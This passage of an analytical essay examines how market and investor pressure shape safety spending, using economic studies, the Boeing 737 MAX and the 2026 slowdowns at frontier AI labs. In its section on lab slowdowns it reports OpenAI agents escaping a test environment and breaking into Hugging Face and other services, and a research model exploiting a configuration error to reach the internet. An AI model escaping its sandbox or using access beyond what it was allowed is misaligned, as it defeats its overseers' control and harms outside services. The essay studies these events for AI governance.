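Jervis's dilemma also requires that no authority exist above the states involved. The US government could bind all American labs to the same rule, but no authority could do so for both American and Chinese companies. These companies also know less about each other than American labs know about one another, because few researchers move between the two countries' leading labs.

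## Time horizons and safety spending under market pressure

Executives also feel competition through their investors, who regularly see a company's revenue and profits but can hardly tell how safe it is. Pressure from investors can make executives neglect the future even if they are personally patient and judge the danger correctly.

### Why managers who know better sacrifice the future

In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) explains how managers can sacrifice future earnings for current ones even when investors are perfectly rational. In his model, a manager can raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year, for instance by skipping a worthwhile investment that outsiders cannot see. Investors can't tell how much any one manager has done this, but they know managers are tempted to, so they mark down reported earnings by the amount they expect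 managers to have added.

Suppose a company would naturally earn 100 this year and investors expect its manager to inflate that by 5. If the company reports 105, investors correctly conclude that it really earned 100. If an honest manager reports 100, they conclude that the company earned only 95, and its share price falls. Managers therefore have a reason to keep inflating earnings even though it doesn't mislead investors, a situation Stein compares to a prisoner's dilemma.

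Let *r* be the return that investors require, π the fraction of the manager's shares that will soon go on sale, and α the amount by which an extra 1 of earnings this year raises investors' forecast for every later year. The manager keeps borrowing from the future until one more unit this year costs next year's earnings

(1 + *r*)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/*r*).

If *r* is 10 percent and the manager has no shares to sell, this comes to 1.10, which is also best for the company. If a tenth of the shares will be sold and α is a half, it comes to 1.83, so the manager acts as if the discount rate were 83 percent.

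In the rule for going fast, impatience alone reversed a cautious leader's decision only when the discount rate reached about 38 percent a year. Pressure from investors could make even a perfectly patient person discount the future that heavily, though Stein's model covers only lost earnings, and only a year ahead.

π can also stand for the chance of a takeover, or for a company's need to raise money by issuing shares. Frontier labs need a lot of outside money, so their π may be high. Their α is harder to guess. Stein expects start-ups to feel less pressure over earnings, because their current results reveal little about their future, and he repeats a joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." But investors in an AI company may watch its revenue growth or its latest model's test scores instead, and a leader can boost those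 at the expense of the future too.

In the model, managers cut the investments that outsiders find hardest to see. Safety work is harder to see in a company's accounts than a new factory, because its cost is often mixed in with ordinary running costs. A company that skips a week of testing or a day of training may therefore look efficient.

Stein gives a suggestive example from Analog Devices, a chipmaker that invested in small technology firms in the early 1980s. In 1985 a change in accounting standards forced it to count those firms' expenses against its own profits. Its yearly investment in them fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its spending on in-house research kept growing.

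The economist Michael Jensen saw investor pressure more favorably, because he thought it stopped managers from wasting shareholders' money on pet projects. Stein accepts that it can do this, but suspects that it also stops good projects.

### What executives say they would give up

In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 finance executives about what their companies might do if they were about to miss an earnings target. Eighty percent said they might cut discretionary spending, which the question defined as including research, advertising and maintenance. Fifty-five percent said they might delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value. Only 8 percent said they might alter accounting assumptions, although that would not harm the business. One executive explained that auditors can challenge a company's accounting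 but not its ordinary business decisions.

In the survey's best-known result, 78 percent of executives said they would give up value to make earnings smoother from one period to the next, which is not quite the same as meeting a target. Most of them would make only a small sacrifice. Of all respondents, 24 percent would make a moderate one and 2 percent a large one.

Graham and colleagues also asked executives about a hypothetical project that would return 16 percent to a company whose capital cost 12 percent, but would take 10 cents a share off this quarter's earnings. On average, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80 percent if the company would still exactly meet analysts' forecasts, and at 59 percent if the project would make it miss. The average was 52 percent when the company was going to miss by 50 cents anyway, so executives were apparently no more willing to invest once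 the target was out of reach.

Technology executives were more willing than others to make these sacrifices. Ninety percent of them might cut discretionary spending, compared with 79 percent elsewhere, and 72 percent might delay a project, compared with 53 percent. But the percentages suggest that only about 40 technology firms took part.

These answers are about what the executives would do, and they don't seem to come from mistaken beliefs. Most of the executives knew they were giving up long-term value, but thought this was better than missing a target because the market punishes a miss so severely. Only about one in ten of the executives approached replied, and apart from the mention of maintenance, none of the questions was about safety.

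### Whether the stock market is to blame

The survey included 46 private companies, whose executives gave answers similar to those of executives at public companies. Of the private-company executives, 86 percent said they might cut discretionary spending to meet a target. One finance chief at a private company said it needed smooth earnings so that its bank wouldn't get nervous.

Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, found a much larger difference in how companies invested. They compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries between 2001 and 2011. The private companies invested substantially more, and their investment responded about four times as strongly to new opportunities. The difference in responsiveness was larger for listed companies whose share prices reacted sharply to earnings news, and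 it vanished for those whose share prices didn't react. This is what one would expect if managers were cutting investment to please the market.

Other researchers have found the opposite. *Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) used tax data and found that listed companies spent about 50 percent more on research and development, relative to their assets, than similar private ones. An earlier version, *The Long and Short of It* (2018), followed companies that changed status and found that they devoted more of their investment to research after listing and less after going private. *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* (Gilje and Taillard, 2016) examined 74,670 natural gas projects and found that private firms responded less to new opportunities than listed ones did. When a promising project needed a lot of capital,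 private firms sold it to a listed company.

Listing gives a company money as well as pressure, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Companies also report research spending separately, so investors can see it, and in Stein's model managers have less reason to cut it than to cut spending investors can't see. A newly listed company could therefore spend more on research and less on safety. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw come closer to measuring safety directly. They found that injury rates fell significantly at companies bought by private equity firms, which they attribute to relief from short-term pressure. But new owners change much besides the pressure, so this is weaker evidence about listing than about buyouts.

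### Injuries near an earnings target

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injury records from American workplaces with their parent companies' earnings. The sample covered 868 companies, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). OHS Insider, a workplace safety publication, reported that about one worker in 24 was injured in a year at companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed or comfortably beat them. After Caskey and Ozel adjusted for other differences, injury rates were still 5 to 15 percent higher when a company met or just beat the forecast.

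The comparison with companies on both sides of the target makes this finding more convincing. If bad management caused the injuries, companies that missed the target should have had at least as many, and if strong demand caused them, the most successful companies should have had the most. Companies that barely met the target also had heavier workloads and unusually low discretionary spending, which is consistent with managers straining to reach it.

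Although analysts' forecasts may tempt managers to cut safety spending, analysts can also make workplaces safer by asking about injuries, which makes such cuts easier to see. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed. These companies also invested more in safety and were more likely to include it in the chief executive's contract. The difference was larger in industries with weak unions, where presumably fewer other people were looking out for workers.

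### Too little cash, or too much to gain

A company may cut safety spending because it is short of money, even if nobody has set it a target. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates rose when American companies took on more debt or unexpectedly lost cash, and fell when they unexpectedly gained it. Companies with higher injury rates were worth substantially less, so the cuts seem to have hurt shareholders as well as workers. Wardlaw told *Canadian Occupational Safety* that a company in trouble often pays its lenders by cutting back on things whose value is harder to measure or takes years to appear.

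More money doesn't always help, though, because prosperity can also make safety more expensive. Suppose a mine produces $20,000 of metal an hour. Stopping for a two-hour inspection costs it $40,000 in lost output, or $60,000 if the price of the metal rises by half. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied this effect in American metal mines, using changes in world prices that no single mine could control. Higher prices led to substantially more injuries and more violations of safety rules. But injuries fell when a change in prices gave mines more cash without making current production more valuable.

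The mines are perhaps a better comparison for frontier labs than companies short of cash are. A lab with plenty of money can easily pay for safety researchers, but each week of delay costs it more in a booming market.

### Airlines that are close to their goals

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and other safety incidents, especially among smaller carriers. This fits the idea that airlines short of money spend less on safety, but bad management might also cause both the low profits and the accidents.

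By contrast, Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found that among 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its goal. According to the university, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7 percent for every 10 percent that profits were above or below the goal. If these reductions compound, an airline 50 percent above or below its goal would be about 30 percent less likely to have an accident than one exactly on it.

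The two findings can both be true, since Rose measured how profitable airlines were and Madsen measured how far they were from a goal. Madsen's result resembles Caskey and Ozel's and the behaviour of weightlifters, who took the most risk when they were behind but close enough to catch up. It fits less well with the findings of Graham and colleagues, who saw little sign in executives' answers that missing a target by a wide margin made them more willing to invest.

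Madsen doubted that anyone at the airlines consciously decided to cut safety to reach a financial goal. If he is right, many small choices reduced safety, and the people who made them might sincerely have denied that it had suffered. But he was interpreting accident records, which contain no evidence of what anyone thought.

### Lenient inspectors and hurried scientists

Competition can directly reward carelessness if customers prefer it. Drivers, for example, want their vehicles to pass emissions tests, even though other people breathe the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 American facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

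Competition probably didn't change what inspectors believed about pollution. An inspector who passes a dirty car can read the test result, so the simplest explanation is that inspectors passed these cars knowingly. The study doesn't prove this, and some of the leniency may have come from giving customers the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who compete for credit rather than customers (this is Carolyn Stein, not the Stein who modelled earnings). These scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit the results in a public database that includes objective measures of quality. The most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and researchers finished them faster and less accurately. This pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests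 that competition caused it, rather than the promising proteins being harder to work on. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

Losing a race to publish a scientific result does less damage than one might expect. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that scooped teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. Their papers were nearly 20 percent less likely to reach a top journal and received 21 percent fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). Hill and Stein also surveyed 877 structural biologists, who significantly overestimated both the chance of being scooped and the damage it would do, as iSchools, an association of information schools, reported. Respondents put the chance at 27 percent.

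This survey result is one of the few findings here about beliefs, and it shows scientists misjudging the threat from rivals rather than the potential for harm. Suppose another month of work would raise a paper's value by 3 percent, and being beaten would lower it by 20 percent. The extra month is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of being beaten by at least 15 percentage points. A scientist who thinks being beaten would lower the paper's value by 60 percent will stop if the month raises that chance by only 5 points. The survey doesn't show that racing caused the exaggerated fear, since anxious people may already have had it when they entered the field.

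### Nuclear plants that became safer

Starting in the late 1990s, utilities with government-regulated prices sold about half of American nuclear reactors to companies that sold power in competitive markets. This seemed likely to make the reactors more dangerous, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was concerned enough to commission a study by Bier, Joosten and colleagues of the possible effects on safety.

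Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how several measures of safety changed at reactors that were sold and at those that were not. This comparison removes any trend common to all reactors and any permanent difference between the two groups. She found that safety improved after the sales, even though the plants also generated more electricity.

A likely reason is that competition made breakdowns more expensive for the owners. A regulated utility earned a return on its investment that depended little on how well its plant ran. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling into a market at $40 per megawatt-hour loses $960,000 for each day it is shut. Equipment failures and safety violations can both lead to a shutdown, so the owner has a financial reason to prevent them.

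This is good evidence that competition need not make a dangerous industry less safe, but it has two limits. No American reactor melted down during these years, so Hausman could measure only lesser problems, which a company might reduce without reducing the chance of a disaster. The result may also depend on American conditions. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, found that how similar reforms affected reactor reliability varied widely between countries, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada.

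Economists who study banks also disagree about how competition affects risk. In 1990 Michael Keeley argued that a bank with a valuable, protected business avoids risk because it would lose that business if it failed. Competition leaves banks with less to lose, he argued, so they take more risks. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló replied in 2005 that competition also lowers the interest that borrowers pay. They argued that borrowers with cheaper loans take fewer risks and default less often, which makes their banks safer.

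### When safety pays

Whether competition raises or lowers safety seems to depend largely on whether people can see the harm, trace it to the company and make the company pay for it. Suppose skipping a safety check saves a company 1 this year but adds 10 to the expected harm it causes next year. If there is a 50 percent chance that someone will trace the harm to the company, and the company would then have to pay for 30 percent of it, skipping the check has an expected cost to the company of 1.5 next year. In Stein's model, the patient manager would keep the check, because that manager gives up at most 1.10 next year to gain 1 now, while the manager under pressure would give up as much as 1.83 and so would skip it.

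If the chance of tracing the harm falls to 10 percent, the expected cost is only 0.3 and both managers skip the check. If the chance stays at 50 percent but the company must bear 60 percent of the harm, the expected cost is 3 and both keep the check. Pressure from investors matters most when the expected cost is between these extremes. Competition can also change the cost. For example, reactor owners lost more from a shutdown once they were selling power in a market.

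| Setting | Who bears the harm | How easily others can trace it | What carelessness costs the firm | Safety or quality under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces near an earnings target | Workers | They see the injury, but rarely the budget cut behind it | Some of its value, later | Worse |
| Emissions tests | The public | Hardly at all | Little, while strictness loses customers | Worse |
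| Protein structures | Later researchers | Fairly easily, from quality scores | Less than coming second | Worse |
| Nuclear reactors | Mainly the owner, unless there is a disaster | Easily, when a plant shuts down | Revenue, at once | Better |

Making quality visible does not always stop people from rushing. Anyone could look up the quality of the protein structures, but scientists still rushed because they expected to lose more by coming second than by publishing a worse structure.

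People's feelings about the harm may also matter. In a mathematical model, Thanassoulis (2022) finds that even a market with many small competitors can resist misconduct if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. A slightly higher chance of a distant catastrophe probably provokes a weaker response than an injured colleague does.

If an AI system deletes customers' files, they quickly notice and can switch to a competitor, but they cannot notice a small increase in the chance that a future system will escape control. Competition could therefore make AI products more reliable while increasing catastrophic risk, in which case a company's good record on everyday failures would be poor evidence that it was managing the larger danger.

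### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had strong reasons to avoid plane crashes, because people notice them, investigators trace their causes, and airlines can buy from another manufacturer. In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five main factors that a US House committee identified in an 18-month investigation, beginning with production pressure and including faulty assumptions about the design and a culture of concealment.

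The pressure came largely from Airbus. In December 2010 it announced the A320neo, a version of its competing jet with more efficient engines. The following summer American Airlines, which had long bought from Boeing, placed a large order for Airbus jets. Boeing soon decided to put new engines on the 737, creating the 737 MAX, instead of designing a new plane. Airlines would save money if their existing 737 pilots could fly the MAX without extra simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required such training.

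The new engines affected how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on data from a single sensor. The committee's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. The engineer in charge of the MAX project, who approved MCAS, told the committee that he had not known about this test or that the software relied on one sensor. According to AirInsight (2020), other employees raised concerns about MCAS that Boeing dismissed or dealt with inadequately.

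The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after the crashes, when it was easy to see which warnings had mattered. The report also cannot show what Boeing would have done without the A320neo. Engineers at companies with no rivals make faulty assumptions too, and the committee also blamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for grossly insufficient oversight. But the promise about training, which was part of Boeing's effort to compete with Airbus, gave the company a clear commercial reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

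The Boeing case is mixed evidence on whether competition changes what executives believe about risk. Some people at Boeing knew of a serious danger, while at least one person with the power to act said he did not. Competitive pressure may have kept the company's working estimate of the danger too low without changing anyone's mind, because bad news didn't reach the people making decisions. NASA's managers and engineers also had very different views of the danger before the *Challenger* accident.

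In December 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts calculated that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Even at an agency with no competitors, a high estimate of the danger did not lead to caution.

The crashes led to a worldwide grounding of the MAX and cost Boeing billions of dollars, but a penalty can deter only a leader who thinks the company might incur it. Suppose a flawed design would cost a company $20 billion, and the true chance of a flaw is 5 percent. The expected loss is $1 billion, enough to justify a long and expensive delay. If the person in charge never heard about a worrying test result and puts the chance at 0.1 percent, the expected loss looks like only $20 million, and the company releases the plane on schedule.

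## What leaders of frontier AI companies have said and done

Investigators could compare what Boeing's engineers knew with what its managers did because they obtained the company's records after the crashes. Frontier labs have released few such records. But their leaders have talked publicly about catastrophe for more than a decade, and some of them slowed down in the second half of 2026.

If competition lowers leaders' estimates of the danger, they should describe less risk in public as rivals catch up, and their descriptions should change more than those of staff with less at stake. If leaders still see the danger but competition keeps them from acting alone, they should go on describing it as serious, put off acting until rivals act too, and ask for rules that bind everyone. Leaders who had become more tolerant of the danger might also go on describing it, but would have little reason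 to ask for such rules. If a lab's competitive position affects how much risk it takes, labs that are behind should take more risk than the lab in front.

### Warnings from 2015 to 2025

In a blog post in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for precautions. It promised to stop competing and start helping if a careful project that shared its values came close to AGI first.

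In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release set off a commercial race, Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group. The statement, which did not commit them to any action, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ..." Elon Musk had gone further in March, when he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In July he announced a new AI company, xAI.

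In his September 2026 essay, Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He says the models of that period could not yet act coherently in the world, deceive people to any great extent or mount cyberattacks. He compares work on their alignment (how far they behave as their developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His belief concerns what a pause would have achieved rather than how dangerous AI is. It may be correct, but it was also a comfortable belief for the head of a company that had just released its first product.

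Few leaders have put a number on the danger more than once. Amodei estimated it at 10 to 25 percent in 2023, and at an Axios event in September 2025 he gave about a 25 percent chance of things going really badly. His estimate shows no sign of having fallen as Anthropic became a much stronger competitor, but two loosely worded answers don't prove much. By November 2026, he had rejected the idea of a fixed probability. He argues that building AI is not like rolling dice, because the danger depends on what builders and governments choose to do, and the right choices can make the risks "very small." He could hold that view and still expect the world as a whole to choose badly.

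### Promises that depend on rivals

The influence of competition is clearer in the companies' written policies than in their leaders' warnings. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs before release. The company said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

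Ten months later, Anthropic narrowed its commitment to hold back a model that could cause a catastrophe. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic promised to delay development and deployment as needed, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."

A company could write either clause without thinking AI had become less dangerous. Both concern how much risk one company's restraint prevents when its rivals don't hold back, which is the "added" risk in the rule for going fast. If a rival has already released a system that helps people build weapons, a second such system probably adds less harm than the first. But OpenAI's clause lets a careless competitor influence OpenAI's standards, and Anthropic's promise lapses in a close race, which Armstrong and colleagues found can be the most dangerous kind. Anthropic's promise also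 depends on how large the company believes its lead is, and a lab that would rather not delay has a reason to believe its lead is small.

Anthropic did accept a commercial loss around the same time. It refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, although it said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. A leader could reasonably conclude that refusing had achieved little. But Claude reached the top of Apple's download chart within days, so restraint may help a company commercially when customers can see it.

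Hassabis has warned that "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that the companies created those conditions themselves by stalling regulation for years. Altman's record gives Tegmark's claim some support. In May 2023 he urged senators to create an agency that would license the most powerful models, but two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. If companies were racing only because none could slow down alone, he should have wanted the rule both times. By 2025, however, the debate in Washington was largely about China, and an American licence would not bind Chinese companies.

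### Calls for a brake, before and after the break-in

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed an international body that could slow AI development, a few days after Anthropic called for the option to pause, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. It did not ask any company to slow down on its own, and it described each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration."

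The statement's signatories included Amodei, Jared Kaplan (Anthropic's chief science officer) and Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist), so it was not a staff revolt against management. Some signatories added comments that were blunter than anything in the statement. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described a "deadly race" that no actor was willing to stop alone. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, feared that international competition would leave less and less margin for error.

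That same month, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services. In August the company announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by rewarding good results. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company said the new safeguards had come at "great cost." According to TechSpot, OpenAI also paused research in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet, and later restarted some of it under tighter controls.

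OpenAI kept releasing products. On 3 September it launched GPT-6 Astra, and demand was so heavy that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, as Siddiqui reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). A company short of computing power may lose less than usual by slowing its training, although Siddiqui does not suggest that this was OpenAI's motive.

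Three days after the launch, Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. He added that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. By 11 September, Altman had told staff that OpenAI might slow down and that he wanted rival labs to do the same.

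Amodei's call for a slowdown came the next day. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Altman pledged to adopt "independent evaluators with employee-like access," Musk wrote "Dario is right," and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the "details need working through," according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026). Of these three replies, only Altman's contained a specific commitment, which was to let in observers rather than to slow down.

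Altman also said his company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported. He could slow his own company without breaking antitrust law, but an agreement among the labs might cause the legal trouble that Charles Prince feared for the banks.

### Three slowdowns

OpenAI had a second incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company paused training of its most capable models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days later, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

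On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the model learns to predict text. Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that their September pause had come "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI," as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

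| Company | What prompted it | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | The July break-in | Some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned runs | Two weeks for some work, longer for the largest runs |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, announced in November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new advanced models | At least six weeks for pretraining |

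*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is almost half of that gap and 11 days is about an eighth.

The delay in pretraining may have been less of a setback than it appeared, because a lab can improve its models without new pretraining. Kaplan gave evidence of this on 4 December. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same pretraining score, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index because of later training. Kaplan was arguing that a limit on pretraining alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. The same objection applies to a delay in pretraining alone.

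Anthropic delayed pretraining. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving the capabilities of future ones, Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Amodei described the wait as experimental.

### Which common rule?

Both companies also asked for rules that would apply to everyone. Altman and Brockman argued that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). They proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence that would move as confidence in safety grew. Unlike Amodei, they did not mention a role for government. In their OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, they also praise commercial competition for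 driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Leaders who believe this have a reason other than profit to keep competing.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's Pachocki had already proposed measuring such a limit by perplexity, which is how badly a pretrained model predicts the next token, or fragment of text. On the logarithmic scale he uses, OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can monitor AI systems better. He published OpenAI's scores even though they help competitors see where the company stands.

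A simple version of this limit would favour OpenAI. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their score per token. If two equally good models each have a total score of 1.4 for an average word, but one divides the word into 2 tokens and the other into 2.5, their scores per token are 0.70 and 0.56. A limit of 0.60 would stop only the second model. Kaplan raised the related problem that each lab measures its models on its own private code.

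Pachocki did say "other measurements," so he may have meant something more complex, and researchers could correct for the difference in tokens. But leaders who sincerely want a common rule can still find it easier to believe in the version that binds their rivals first. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to get all the frontier labs to agree. The American government was another obstacle. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause."

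### Why they slowed down

A strict version of the trap cannot explain these slowdowns. In the two-firm game, going fast is the better choice whatever the rival does, yet OpenAI slowed in August without waiting for anyone. A straightforward explanation is that the break-in raised leaders' estimates of how much risk their speed adds. The game assumes that a firm's speed adds 4 percentage points to the risk. If its leader came to believe the figure was above about 5.1, being careful would be the better choice even against a fast rival. A leader who raised the estimate from 4 points to 6 after an alarming incident would therefore slow down even if the rival did not.

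In a Fortune interview, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman called the break-in OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call. Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace: the break-in, and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He urged every frontier company to act as if the break-in had happened to it. These responses fit the finding that a vivid near miss can make people more careful.

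Incidents don't explain everything, though. Both companies had asked for the option to slow down in June, before the break-in, and Amodei said that no incident lay behind Anthropic's delay. He may have responded to the same dangers without an incident at his own company, or to growing public alarm. In September, Altman gave a reason of the second kind, which someone who cared only about reputation could also accept. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports him saying that the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

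Some critics think these companies act mostly out of self-interest. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," meaning that it exaggerated the danger to get rules that suited it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. He sees a long history of technology companies saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. OpenAI could reply that it prefers one federal rule to many state ones, since Altman has said he would welcome a federal framework.

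Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but matters less to him than commercial ambition. "He is not worried enough to delay going public," Karpf wrote in September. Anthropic sold its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei announced the training delay 11 days later. He would probably have announced it before the sale if he had wanted to impress investors, or waited until afterward if he had feared it would put them off, but the dates alone cannot show whether either consideration mattered.

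OpenAI said it would not sell shares in 2026 while it continued its safety work. By Karpf's test, this should count in favour of Altman, whose sincerity Karpf doubts. The test is weak because companies put off share sales for many reasons.

### The argument for a careful leader

Amodei argues that a company can compete without making the danger worse. In what he calls the race to the top, a careful company shows that responsible practices are possible, and market pressure makes others copy them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practices soon afterward, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

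He also admits the main difficulty, which is that leading gives a company more influence on others but also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy overall, and says the company has several times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission.

Suppose Anthropic's example removes 3 percentage points of risk from the rest of the industry, while its presence at the front adds 2 by making everyone hurry, so that the company lowers the total risk by 1 point. If the example is only half as effective as its leader thinks, it removes 1.5 points, and the company raises the total by half a point. Nobody has measured either effect, so whether Anthropic makes the world safer depends on how two guesses compare. Its leader has a stake in both. He has also explained to many recruits why he thinks the company's example reduces risk, which may have strengthened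 his own belief, just as preparing to argue a position strengthened the debaters' belief in it.

The record since 2025 partly supports the theory. Altman promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators within hours. But Anthropic's policy change in February counts against the theory, because it made the company's restraint depend on its lead. Tegmark said that all the labs give in to their incentives, and that Anthropic was the most striking example because it had always talked so much about safety.

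When Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. If he is right, Anthropic's reputation for care could do harm by attracting researchers who would otherwise have stayed out of the race.

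Amodei says he would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This condition is hard to meet, because a leader can always hope that the next method will work. It would be easier to judge whether the condition had been met if he had said in advance what evidence would change his mind.

### Do leaders see less danger than their staff?

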